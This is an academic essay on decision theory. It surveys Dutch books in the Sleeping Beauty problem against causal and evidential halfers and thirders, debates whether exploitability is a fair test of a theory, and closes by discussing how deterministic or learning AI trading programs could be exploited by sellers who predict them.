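Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget the waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all the rules, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. What should her credence (degree of confidence) then be that the coin landed heads?

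Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes. Thirders answer 1/3. Elga argued that if the coin landed tails, today is as likely to be Monday as Tuesday. He added that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. The three possible wakings are therefore equally probable, and only one of them follows heads.

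Beauty's bets depend on her decision theory as well as her credence, so finding out which answer loses money does not by itself settle the dispute. If the coin landed tails, she has the same beliefs, desires and way of choosing at both wakings, so her choice at one is strong evidence of her choice at the other. Because of the drug, neither choice affects the other, and her other waking therefore takes the place of the predictor.

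### Hitchcock's book against causal halfers

Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book of 2004 has one bet on Sunday and another that the bookie offers at every waking:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's bet | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday's bet | no waking | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair at a credence of 1/2, and the bookie can add a few cents to make a halfer prefer to accept. A causal halfer who has just woken holds fixed whatever she does at any other waking. Accepting now wins her $10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $10 if it landed tails:

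1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $10 = $0

With the extra cents, she accepts every time and ends up nearly $5 poorer, although she could have refused all the bets.

On Sunday, she can already see that accepting the bet at every waking would lose her $5 on average, because she would win $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. Foreseeing this does not protect her, because Sunday's bet is still slightly favourable. She takes it, and it turns the average loss into a sure one. Like the buyer who pays the opt-out fee, she would pay on Sunday to avoid the later bets.

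An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts at any other waking:

1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5

She therefore refuses, and the Dutch book fails. Draper and Pust made this objection to Hitchcock's argument in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (2008), following an earlier observation by Arntzenius. They offered a different Dutch book, in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before the bookie offers her a bet.

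Their book works against halfers who agree with Lewis that learning it is Monday should raise Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3. For example, after Hitchcock's Sunday bet, the bookie could offer her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. This bet is fair at a credence of 2/3, and Beauty again loses $5 overall however the coin lands. She makes only one choice after waking, so following EDT does not protect her. The book fails against "double halfers", who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday.

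### Briggs's book against evidential thirders

Thirders have their own difficulties. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a thesis whose chapter on Sleeping Beauty became an article in 2010, describes a book against thirders who follow EDT:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Monday's bet | −$20 | +$5 |
| Tuesday's bet | no waking | +$5 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

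When she wakes, an evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win $5 twice if it is tails:

1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0

Again, she accepts if offered a few extra cents. A causal thirder counts only the $5 she could win today, values the bet at about −$3.33, and refuses. An evidential halfer counts both wins but gives tails a probability of only 1/2, so she values it at −$5 and refuses too.

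The evidential thirder's mistake is to count the extra waking twice. It raises her credence in tails, and it also doubles what she expects to win on tails. A causal halfer, by contrast, doesn't count it at all. Causal thirders and evidential halfers each count it once, so they accept the same bets. Both accept a bet when this sum is positive:

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W)

Here *W* is a way the experiment could go, P(W) is its probability on Sunday, N(W) is the number of wakings and X(W) is what the bet pays at each waking. The sum is also the expected total payoff, using Sunday's probabilities, of accepting the bet at every waking. If this is positive for every bet Beauty accepts, the bets cannot add up to a sure loss.

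Briggs proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books, assuming that accepting a bet gives Beauty no evidence about what she is betting on. The proof suggests that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. It also makes Beauty's credence hard to infer from her bets, because an evidential halfer may bet at a thirder's odds. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should maximise the growth rate of her wealth, and that this makes her bet as a thirder, but betting this way doesn't show that she has a thirder's credence.

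A simpler Dutch book seems to work against every thirder. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that loses $20 on heads and wins $10 on tails, so she loses $5 either way. Joseph Halpern defended a book of this kind, but Hitchcock had pointed out that it breaks the rule that the bookie must know no more than the agent. If the bookie makes the second offer only on Monday, Beauty can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she refuses. If he makes it at every waking, she wins $10 twice on tails and finishes $5 ahead.

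### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Evidential halfers are safe only while every waking gives Beauty the same information. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, varies that information by waking her in rooms of different colours. She now wakes on both days and, as before, has no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

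The bookie sells her a bet on Sunday that costs $20 and pays $42 if the room on Tuesday will be grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". He offers her nothing in a grey room. The four sequences of rooms are equally likely, and her net gains and losses are:

| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
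|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +$9 | +$9 | none |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

Both theories favour Sunday's bet, which is worth $1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three sequences are still possible, and each includes exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders should agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The chance that the coin landed on "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal decision theorist counts only the bet in front of her, while an evidential decision theorist assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room:

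Causal value of accepting: 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2

Evidential value of accepting: 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4

The causalist refuses. The evidentialist accepts, and by the same reasoning accepts in a black room, so she is sure to lose $2.

On Sunday, accepting at every opportunity is worth −$3 on average, so the evidentialist would rather commit to refusing. The bet looks better in the white room because the colour rules out the sequence "black, grey", the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money, so she counts what she would win in a black room but no longer what she could lose there. The homeowner with the termite letter would also choose to refuse if she settled her policy before the evidence arrived.

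The Dutch book depends on the assumption that Beauty's accepting in a white room is evidence that she accepts in a black one, even though she can tell the rooms apart. An evidentialist could escape by denying this. Conitzer finds this denial unreasonable because the bets are symmetric between white and black. He says that if we saw Kim being kind to someone on her left, we would also expect her to be kind to someone on her right.

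He grants that some extra fact could break the connection. For example, a brain examination could show that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But it could equally show that colour has no influence on her decisions, and EDT has to handle that case too. The connection doesn't have to be perfect either, because with these stakes an evidentialist accepts whenever accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by more than 33 percentage points.

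### Korzukhin's book against causal thirders

Causal thirders escape all three of these books, but in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Theodore Korzukhin presents one against them, using a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. He concludes that his Dutch book and Briggs's together support halfing, since thirders can lose money under either decision theory. He also concludes that his and Hitchcock's together count against CDT, since causalists can lose money with either credence.

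Korzukhin's diagnosis is that CDT gives weight to outcomes the agent knows to be impossible. This also fits Hitchcock's book, where the causal halfer considers accepting today and refusing on the other day, although she expects to choose the same way both times. A simple game, which is not Korzukhin's, shows how giving weight to such outcomes can make a causalist lose money even when her credence in heads is irrelevant.

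Suppose Beauty wakes on both days, and each time may press a left button, a right button or neither. Pressing the same button twice costs her $2 in total, and pressing two different buttons wins her $5. Pressing a button at only one waking wins $1, and never pressing wins nothing. Let *p*₀ be her probability that she presses neither button at the other waking. The causal values are:

Average of the two buttons: $1.50 − *p*₀ × $0.50

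Neither button: $1 − *p*₀ × $1

One of the buttons therefore always looks at least 50 cents better than pressing neither, just as one of the boxes always seems worth buying in the Adversarial Offer. If Beauty always reaches the same answer from the same information, she presses the same button twice and loses $2. An evidentialist foresees this and presses neither. Briggs's proof does not cover this game, because pressing a button is evidence about Beauty's other choice, which affects the payoff. As in the Adversarial Offer, a causalist who chose between the buttons at random would do well.

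### Which book catches whom

The table shows how much each type of Beauty thinks the waking bet is worth in the Dutch books by Hitchcock, Briggs and Conitzer, before the bookie adds any extra cents. She accepts if that value is $0 or more, since a few added cents make even a $0 bet favorable to her.

| Beauty's theory and credence | Hitchcock | Briggs | Conitzer | Books that catch her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
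| Causal halfer | $0 | −$7.50 | −$2 | Hitchcock |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$3.33 | −$2 | Korzukhin |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$5 | +$4 | Conitzer |
| Evidential thirder | −$10 | $0 | +$4 | Briggs, Conitzer |

Every combination of credence and decision theory is vulnerable to at least one of these books, so neither of Korzukhin's conclusions is secure. Halfers are vulnerable to Hitchcock's book if they follow CDT and to Conitzer's if they follow EDT. Conitzer's book alone works against evidentialists whatever their credence, so the argument against EDT is as good as the one against CDT.

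In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that thirding satisfies the standard principles of rationality once one represents the problem correctly, and that this explains why thirders are not vulnerable to diachronic Dutch books. The second claim fits causal thirders, who avoid a sure loss on Hitchcock's bets, but it cannot be true of every thirder, because evidential thirders accept the bets in Briggs's Dutch book.

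Zhang's *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty to use. One of his objections is that causalists normally hold fixed what has already happened, whereas on Monday, Tuesday's choice still lies ahead. This is not a strong objection, because the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's, so CDT holds Tuesday's choice fixed too.

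He also argues that a causalist who knew about Hitchcock's bets would refuse to take part in the experiment, so her loss is not certain. She would want to leave, since she expects the waking bets to cost her $5. But a bookie could charge her $4 for permission to leave, and she would pay, although refusing the bets would have cost her nothing.

Zhang's other objection is that the causal halfer's losses grow with the number of wakings. If tails led to 100 wakings instead of two, she would still find each bet fair. At Hitchcock's stakes, she would lose $1,000 on the waking bets if the coin landed tails and win back only $15 from the Sunday bet. An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bets however many wakings there were. Zhang recommends EDT for this reason, but evidential halfers are still vulnerable to Conitzer's Dutch book.

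### How much depends on forgetting?

Memory loss can make a sensible person exploitable. Suppose a woman had soup for dinner tonight and knows that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate. Today she is sure that she had soup, so she would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she did. Next year she might sell it for 20 cents, losing 70 cents overall. Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal self-doubt, meaning that the agent suspects her later beliefs won't fit her present ones. Someone who expects to forget things has good reason for self-doubt, so a Dutch book of the second kind doesn't show that she is irrational.

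The same excuse doesn't work for Beauty. The drug creates the opportunity for the bookie, but it doesn't explain why the causal halfer accepts Hitchcock's waking bet, because the other three types of Beauty take the same drug and refuse. Forgetting doesn't explain the bets in the coloured rooms either, since causalists forget just as much as evidentialists and still refuse.

The drug does make it easier to treat the two wakings as separate agents. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, makes a related defence of CDT with a game for pairs of players. In the game, a causalist paired with another causalist would have faced an expected loss of $15 if she had left her box closed. Leaving it closed would have been irrational, so the post denies that causalists are irrational just because they can be exploited in such games. Beauty's case is similar in that she cannot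 control what she does at her other waking, or even remember it. But unlike the players, who have separate money, Beauty draws on the same money at both wakings and wants the same total at each.

Conitzer shows that his Dutch book also works without memory loss if twins take Beauty's place. One twin, White, wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other, Black, wakes whenever she would have woken in a black one. Half the time both wake, in separate rooms, and otherwise only one does. The twins think alike, can't communicate and share a bank account. The Sunday bet is split into two equal halves, both settled through that account.

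A twin who wakes assigns probability 2/3 to the other being awake and assumes the other will choose as she does. If both are evidentialists, each values the waking bet at +$4, and together they are certain to lose $2. Conitzer admits that it is less clear that a sure loss shows irrationality when two people share the loss. But the twins, like the buyer on Monday and Tuesday in the Opt-Out case, have exactly the same goal.

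An evidentialist could stop treating her choice as evidence about similar choices elsewhere but still treat it as evidence about, for example, a predictor's forecast. Conitzer is not sure that this distinction is coherent. The evidentialist would also lose the evidential argument for cooperating with a psychological twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The Sleeping Beauty Dutch books need no predictor, but they need something else unusual, either an agent who forgets or two agents who think alike. The buyer who pays the opt-out fee is a single person with an intact memory, so if one accepts that the seller can predict him, he has less excuse for his loss than Beauty does.

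## Is it fair to judge a theory by whether its followers can be exploited?

Followers of any theory of choice can lose money in a rigged game, so a loss counts against a theory only if the test was fair. Philosophers have proposed conditions for fairness based on what the bookie knows, what the agent can refuse, and how the payoffs depend on the agent. Some think that no test involving several choices over time could be fair.

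### What the bookie knows

A seller who has forecast her customer's choice seems to break the rule that a bookie may know no more than the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer this objection by having an outside predictor hand the seller sealed boxes. A similar arrangement works for XOR Blackmail, where the predictor knows whether the house has termites, but someone else could collect the $1,000 without learning what she found. Demski's buy-back bet needs no such arrangement, because the bookie uses only numbers that the agent also has.

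Gustafsson mentions a weaker condition from Briggs, that the bookie's behaviour must match what the agent expects. Under this condition, the seller may look inside the boxes as long as the buyer knows how the seller will use what she sees. The Dutch book against thirders that Halpern defended fails both conditions, because it depends on Beauty not realising that the bookie makes his offer only on Monday.

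### Walking away

In the Adversarial Offer, its Opt-Out version and Psycho Insurance, an agent who refuses everything keeps the money he started with. The homeowner in XOR Blackmail may have termites whatever she does, but ignoring the letter costs her nothing.

The Newcomb Coin Toss fails this condition because the agent has to play, so nobody could regularly profit by offering the game to an evidentialist. This does not excuse the fee she pays, since she could have played without paying it.

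### Rewards for acts and rewards for theories

If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, their deaths would not show that CDT gives bad advice. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who receive the real treatment. The placebo group does better, but the treatment may still work. He therefore requires conditions for reward and punishment that can be stated without referring to the theory an agent holds.

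Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, whether or not they accept EDT. A causalist who was going to take one box by mistake would also find the million. The Adversarial Offer meets it too, because the seller would fill the boxes the same way for a customer who bought on impulse. She may prefer causal decision theorists as customers, but that does not change the payoff from buying.

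Greene thinks of such cases as experiments, and points out that one can vary either the act or the theory. If we hold the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem fixed and vary only the act, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If we instead vary the theory that people follow before the predictor examines them, one-boxers do far better. He suggests that the two sides really disagree about which of these to vary, not about the right definition of expected value.

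The Adversarial Offer also gives different results in the two experiments. With the contents fixed, at least one box is worth buying, but people whose theory leads them to buy lose money on average. A causal theorist who thinks that only acts matter can dismiss that loss as he dismisses the two-boxer's missing million. That reply doesn't work for the opt-out fee, because there the two experiments agree. Even with the contents fixed, refusing both the opt-out and the boxes leaves the buyer 20 cents better off than paying the fee.

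### Equal opportunities

Wells's equal-opportunity condition excludes most of the cases with a predictor. The seller puts more in the boxes for customers she expects to decline, and in Psycho Insurance the forecast differs between people who press the button and people who don't. Hitchcock's bets and Conitzer's coloured rooms satisfy the condition, because what each bet pays depends only on fair coin tosses.

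But Wells needed the condition to compare the wealth of different people. To judge whether an agent was exploited, we compare what the agent got with what the same agent could have had. The buyer who pays the opt-out fee could have kept his 20 cents, and it does not matter whether someone else would have faced fuller boxes.

### A certain loss

Critics prefer arguments that rest on a guaranteed loss because causal and evidential decision theorists calculate expected losses differently. But the two sides can agree on an expected loss if they calculate it early enough. Before the termite letter arrives, they agree on the average cost of being a payer, and on Monday a causal decision theorist accepts that Tuesday's purchase will lose him money on average.

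Some losses fall between certain and merely expected. Gustafsson considers a money pump against agents who care only about things that come in whole units, in which the exploiter gets the money only with some probability but risks nothing. XOR Blackmail has the same structure, because the blackmailer may get nothing but cannot lose.

The table applies the conditions on which the cases differ. It measures each loss against what the agent could have had by choosing otherwise.

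| Case | Whom it catches | Can refuse at no cost | Same opportunities for all | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Orthodox causalists | Yes | No | Expected |
| Opt-Out fee | Orthodox causalists | Yes | No | Certain |
| Psycho Insurance | Followers of some causal theories | Yes | No | Certain |
| Hitchcock's bets | Causal halfers | Yes | Yes | Certain |
| Newcomb Coin Toss | Evidentialists | No | Disputed | Certain |
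| XOR Blackmail | Evidentialists | Yes | Yes, before the letters go out | Possible, with no chance of a gain |
| Coloured rooms | Evidentialists | Yes | Yes | Certain |

Hitchcock's bets and the coloured rooms both meet every condition for fairness, and they work against followers of different theories, so requiring fairness in this sense does not clear either theory. Someone who wants to dismiss both results has to attribute them to the drug that makes Beauty forget, or object to all Dutch books that are spread over time.

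### Two people, one bookie

Christensen (1991) objects in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* that a bookie can make the same kind of profit from two people. Suppose Ann thinks rain is 70 per cent likely and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent likely. The bookie sells Ann a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from Ben for 45 cents. Ann and Ben each expect to gain 5 cents. The payments for rain cancel, so the bookie keeps the 20-cent difference whatever the weather. Nobody would conclude that Ann or Ben is irrational, since people may reasonably disagree. Replacing Ben with Ann as she will be tomorrow gives a diachronic Dutch book, and Christensen asks why this should prove any more than the two-person version.

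This is a good objection to books that exploit a change of opinion, but it has less force against the opt-out fee, because the buyer has the same evidence and opinion about the forecast on both days. Ann and Ben would be safe from their bookie if they had the same beliefs. In the version with the buyer's wife, the couple do have the same beliefs, and the seller still collects the fee.

The principle of Reflection raises a related worry. It requires an agent's present beliefs to fit the beliefs she expects to have later. People can violate it innocently, for instance when they know they will forget things, yet everyone who violates it is open to a diachronic Dutch book. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether we should therefore distrust all such arguments, including Lewis's argument about how to revise beliefs. Briggs tries to save some of them by separating incoherence from self-doubt, but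 the article disputes Briggs's standard for coherence.

The opt-out buyer is hard to place on either side of Briggs's distinction. He expects his later self to make a bad purchase, which looks like self-doubt. But he endorses the theory that will lead him to buy, whereas a woman who expects to forget her dinner does not think forgetting is the right response to her evidence.

### Deciding offers one at a time

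Isaac Levi denied that money pumps and diachronic Dutch books prove what their proponents claim. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* discusses them, along with synchronic Dutch books, as arguments that someone who violates a constraint will act to his guaranteed disadvantage. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who wrote the paper, has stressed that such schemes work only against an agent who decides on each offer separately. Someone who considered all the offers together would see the loss and choose a better combination. On this view, a sure loss may show only that the agent failed to coordinate his decisions.

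The buyer in the Opt-Out case fits this description, although if he settled both days' choices together, he would avoid the fee but still buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore advise caution about cases with several decisions. They add that anyone who refuses to consider such cases still has to deal with the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one decision and so leaves nothing to coordinate.

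Supporters of a more radical view, known as time-slice rationality, hold that every basic requirement of rationality concerns an agent at a single time. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a theory of practical rationality should evaluate decisions and not ordinary outward actions, and uses this idea to rebut money pumps and diachronic Dutch books. On the time-slice view, if the buyer decides correctly on both Monday and Tuesday, his 20-cent loss is unfortunate but not irrational.

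In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to reject dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality. He thinks a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. Some defenders of updateless decision theory identify rationality with winning, and DiGiovanni answers that time-slice rationality is itself a claim about what winning means. On that view, adding up an agent's money over a week would not settle who had won.

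If time-slice rationality is correct, a sure loss doesn't show that the agent broke a rule about consistency over time. The loss can still be a reason to look for a mistake on one of the days. Oesterheld and Conitzer locate the mistake in Tuesday's purchase, a decision made at a single time. A supporter of time-slice rationality can therefore agree with them, and needs a separate argument to defend CDT.

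### What expected-utility theory owes to money pumps

Anyone who rejects all these arguments also loses a defence that philosophers give for maximising expected utility, the rule that CDT and EDT share. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for three of the four basic axioms from which the rule follows: completeness (any two prospects can be compared), transitivity (if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C) and independence (mixing two prospects with the same third one does not reverse their order). For the fourth, continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that one can accept expected utility for other reasons, but they think it odd to accept such arguments when they support expected utility and reject them when they go beyond it.

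A causal theorist has a better answer than they suggest, because he can accept all of Gustafsson's arguments without accepting that the fee refutes CDT. Gustafsson also argues that agents who maximise expected utility and use foresight can't be exploited, even by an infinite series of offers. The opt-out buyer maximises causal expected utility and looks ahead, yet he loses 20 cents. These claims are compatible because Gustafsson's agents keep the same preferences throughout, whereas on Monday the buyer would rather walk away than buy on Tuesday, but by Tuesday he would rather buy. The causal theorist would still have to explain why it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free when the cause is a cycle of preferences, but acceptable when the cause is a reversal that the agent foresaw.

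### Coins and signals

Weatherson's game against comparisons of wealth starts with a fair coin, which lands where the player can see it and a demon cannot. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon has predicted with near-perfect accuracy what the player would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. He is rewarded for guessing correctly. The player's payoffs are:

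| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory favours "Up", which pays at least 40 when "Down" pays nothing. The theories differ after tails. If the demon expected "Up" after tails as well, the announcement tells him nothing, so he tosses a coin of his own to make his guess. He does the same if he hears "Down" when he expected "Up" in both cases. If he expected "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails. The player's average payoffs after tails are therefore:

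| | Demon expected "Up" | Demon expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist trusts the demon to have foreseen her choice, so she compares a payoff of 34 with one of 44 and announces "Down". The demon can tell from her announcements how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

Under J. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, the player adds up each row. "Up" totals 74 and "Down" totals 66, so she announces "Up" however the coin lands. The demon has to guess at random, and she averages:

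(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

If the 400 were some other amount, *x*, Gallow's follower would average (108 + *x*) / 4, while the evidentialist would still average 42. The two averages are equal when *x* is 60. If *x* were 20, Gallow's follower would average 32 and the evidentialist would be richer. Changing *x* would not change what either of them announces, because *x* is a payoff for heads and they disagree only about tails.

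The ranking by wealth thus depends on a number that plays no part in the disputed choice. Weatherson attributes this to the fact that, under both theories, a choice depends only on what can still happen, whereas a comparison of winnings depends on which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. He concludes that evidentialists cannot coherently use their greater wealth in Newcomb's problem as an argument for EDT. He also does not treat the 127 as an argument for Gallow's theory, whose followers do worse in Newcomb's problem.

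Wells's condition would exclude this game too. The demon learns something when the evidentialist says "Up" but nothing when Gallow's follower does, so after heads only Gallow's follower has a chance of 400. But an evidentialist who wants to keep the taunt about riches cannot appeal to this condition, because Newcomb's problem fails it too.

A third player could choose her whole policy before the demon's forecast. She would always announce "Up" if *x* were above 60, and would announce "Down" after tails if *x* were below 60. She would do at least as well as the other two players at any value of *x*. Weatherson aims his argument at theories on which an agent considers only what can still happen, and he does not claim that it affects defenders of policy-based theories such as FDT. He thinks those theories face other problems, particularly when an agent knows that a generally reliable predictor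 has made a mistake. Greene, who does judge theories by their success, suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

Weatherson's criticism is weaker against exploitation arguments than against comparisons of wealth. Nobody in his game pays for anything, and the evidentialist's 42 is only a missed gain. But in the Opt-Out case, the buyer considers the price, the prize and the fee when deciding.

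### When is EDT consistent over time?

Demski argues that EDT is dynamically consistent in an important class of problems, those where payoffs depend only on the acts an agent actually performs and not on the policy that settles what it would have done in other situations. If everything that could happen is drawn as a branching tree, choosing one act over another changes which branch the agent follows but not the payoffs on other branches. The value of a later act from the starting point is then its value when the time comes, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. Multiplying by the same probability cannot reverse a ranking, so the agent's earlier and later preferences agree, and it has no reason to regret its later choices in advance.

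The original Newcomb problem satisfies his condition, but XOR Blackmail and the version of Newcomb with transparent boxes do not. The Newcomb Coin Toss seems to satisfy the condition taken literally, because the forecast affects only the light and not the payoffs. Yet an evidentialist who looks at the light will buy a box that she had hoped to take for free.

The trouble arises because buyers see the light on less often, so the probability of reaching each point differs between the two acts. If both acts went with an even chance of seeing it on, buying would be worth about −$333 (the average of $3,000 and −$3,667) and taking the box for free about −$667 (the average of $2,667 and −$4,000). She would then prefer to buy both before and after she looked. Demski's argument therefore needs the stronger condition that what the agent observes does not depend on a forecast of how she will respond.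 The termite letter and the message about the baseball bet violate this condition too.

The coloured-rooms case violates a different part of the argument, even though no one in it predicts anything. Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, including in the sequence where she never sees white, so her act is connected with payoffs on branches other than her own.

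Demski notes that one could defend the consistency of CDT in a similar way, by asking only whether a causalist, before Newcomb's problem, would want someone to change his later choice to one-boxing and leave everything else alone. He would not, because the change would not affect the forecast. But he would gladly commit himself to one-boxing before the forecast, so Demski does not find this notion of consistency very useful. The case of the opt-out buyer supports Demski's judgement. The causal value of being made to buy B1 is $0.50 on both Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer is consistent by the narrow standard, but he still pays the fee.

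### A proof of irrationality or a practical cost

People who cite exploitability against a theory may have either of two complaints in mind. One is that a possible loss reveals a fault in the agent's reasoning, even if nobody ever exploits it. The opt-out fee, for example, shows that a causal decision theorist puts two different values on the same purchase without having learned anything in between. The loss is only evidence of the fault because, as Gustafsson observes, losing money freely is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it.

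The other complaint is that the losses themselves are a drawback of following the theory. In a 1996 article on degrees of belief, Christensen reports that critics commonly reply that there are no clever bookies who know people's degrees of belief and can force them to bet. These critics add that even real practical trouble would not obviously show that anything was wrong with the beliefs.

The reply is weaker when the agent bets willingly, because others then have a profit motive to set the trap. Oesterheld and Conitzer make this point against CDT. They also consider a causalist who says that CDT was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is like testing a car underwater. They answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. And if CDT does not cover the offer, predictable agents still need a theory that does.

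Several of the fairness conditions no longer matter on the practical reading. A seller cares about how much her scheme costs to set up and whether customers will accept her offers. She does not care whether her profit is certain or only likely, or whether other customers had better opportunities. She would also happily use private information, but the resulting losses would not count against CDT in particular, because anyone can lose to a better-informed seller.

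By that standard, the cases differ greatly. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller who predicts slightly better than chance can profit from willing buyers. The organiser of the Newcomb Coin Toss needs a far more reliable predictor and players who cannot leave. XOR Blackmail works with a much weaker predictor, but the blackmailer also has to find out which houses have termites. The coloured rooms require an amnesia drug or a pair of twins who think alike. If the coloured rooms show that EDT is irrational, they show it just as well as the opt-out fee shows that CDT is, but a bookie would find far more opportunities to profit by selling boxes.

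An agent can also reduce its practical losses without abandoning its theory if it binds itself, before anyone makes a forecast, not to buy the boxes or pay the blackmailer. This precaution does not rebut the charge of irrationality, because the agent would be guarding against advice it still considers correct.

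## Artificial agents that trade with parties able to predict them

Anyone who sells boxes to causal decision theorists has to predict what each customer will do. If the customer is a computer program, the seller may be able to do this by running it.

Suppose a company buys goods online using a program that follows causal decision theory. The program is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. A seller has obtained a copy, and the day before she makes the Adversarial Offer, she runs it on the exact wording of the offer. The copy chooses B2, so she puts $3 in B1 and nothing in B2. The next day, the company's program receives the same offer and buys B2, which is empty.

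The seller can predict the program without understanding how it works. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that one could in principle predict any deterministic physical agent by making or simulating an atom-by-atom copy. Nobody can copy a person this way, but copying software is routine. Other agents may be able to duplicate or inspect an AI system's code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore suggests that AI systems may often face the situations decision theorists have imagined.

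A seller with a copy of the agent can also try a thousand versions of the offer on it and measure how accurately she predicts its choices before she risks any money. A person would remember the earlier attempts and might become suspicious.

### The cost of 1,000 offers

With a perfect copy, the seller takes $1 from the program at every sale, or $1,000 over 1,000 offers.

Many copies would be less exact. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, note that two agents built on language models are exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A seller might know which model a company uses but not the instructions the company gave it. If her forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time, the program would lose on average 25 cents an offer, or $250 in total.

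Over this many sales, good and bad luck largely cancel out. If the seller's errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $41, and the chance that the program breaks even is less than one in ten million. The distinction between an expected loss and a sure loss matters to philosophers, but with odds like these it would make little difference to the company.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this may not protect them. If the copy chooses B1 in three runs out of four, a seller who puts money only in B2 will be right about 75 per cent of the time. She loses her advantage only if the program chooses the two boxes about equally often and she cannot predict the individual choices.

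### Programs that learn from their results

A program that learns from experience may stop buying, depending on what it records. Suppose it tracks its average earnings from each act. Against the same seller, the averages approach −$0.25 for each box and $0 for declining, so it soon starts to decline. These averages estimate what the evidential formula calculates, so the program ends up behaving like an evidential decision theorist, although nobody programmed it to use that theory.

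Now suppose the seller opens both boxes after each sale, and the program records how often each one contained money. If the program buys the two boxes equally often, each will contain money half the time, so it will calculate a causal value of $0.50 for buying either box. More data will confirm this figure, and the program will keep losing about $250 per 1,000 offers.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an early experiment with simple reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour in response to rewards. The learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma and learned to choose the acts with the highest expected reward. But a learner may be unable to settle on the best act when a predictor responds to what it has learned.

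According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse showed in 2021 that agents which learn a value for each act can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never settle on the best policy. This is a problem in the Adversarial Offer, where declining is not ratifiable, so these agents cannot settle on it.

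Suppose the program has learned to decline but still tries a box once in every 100 offers, in case conditions have changed. The seller can predict its usual choice but not these trials. She expects it to decline, so she fills both boxes, and the trial earns $2. Buying then looks profitable, and the program starts buying again. The seller predicts this too, and the program loses $1 on each purchase until its estimated profit from buying falls below zero. If it gives each new result a small fixed weight, about two losses cancel the gain. It then declines until the next trial. The program roughly breaks even, but it keeps switching between buying and declining.

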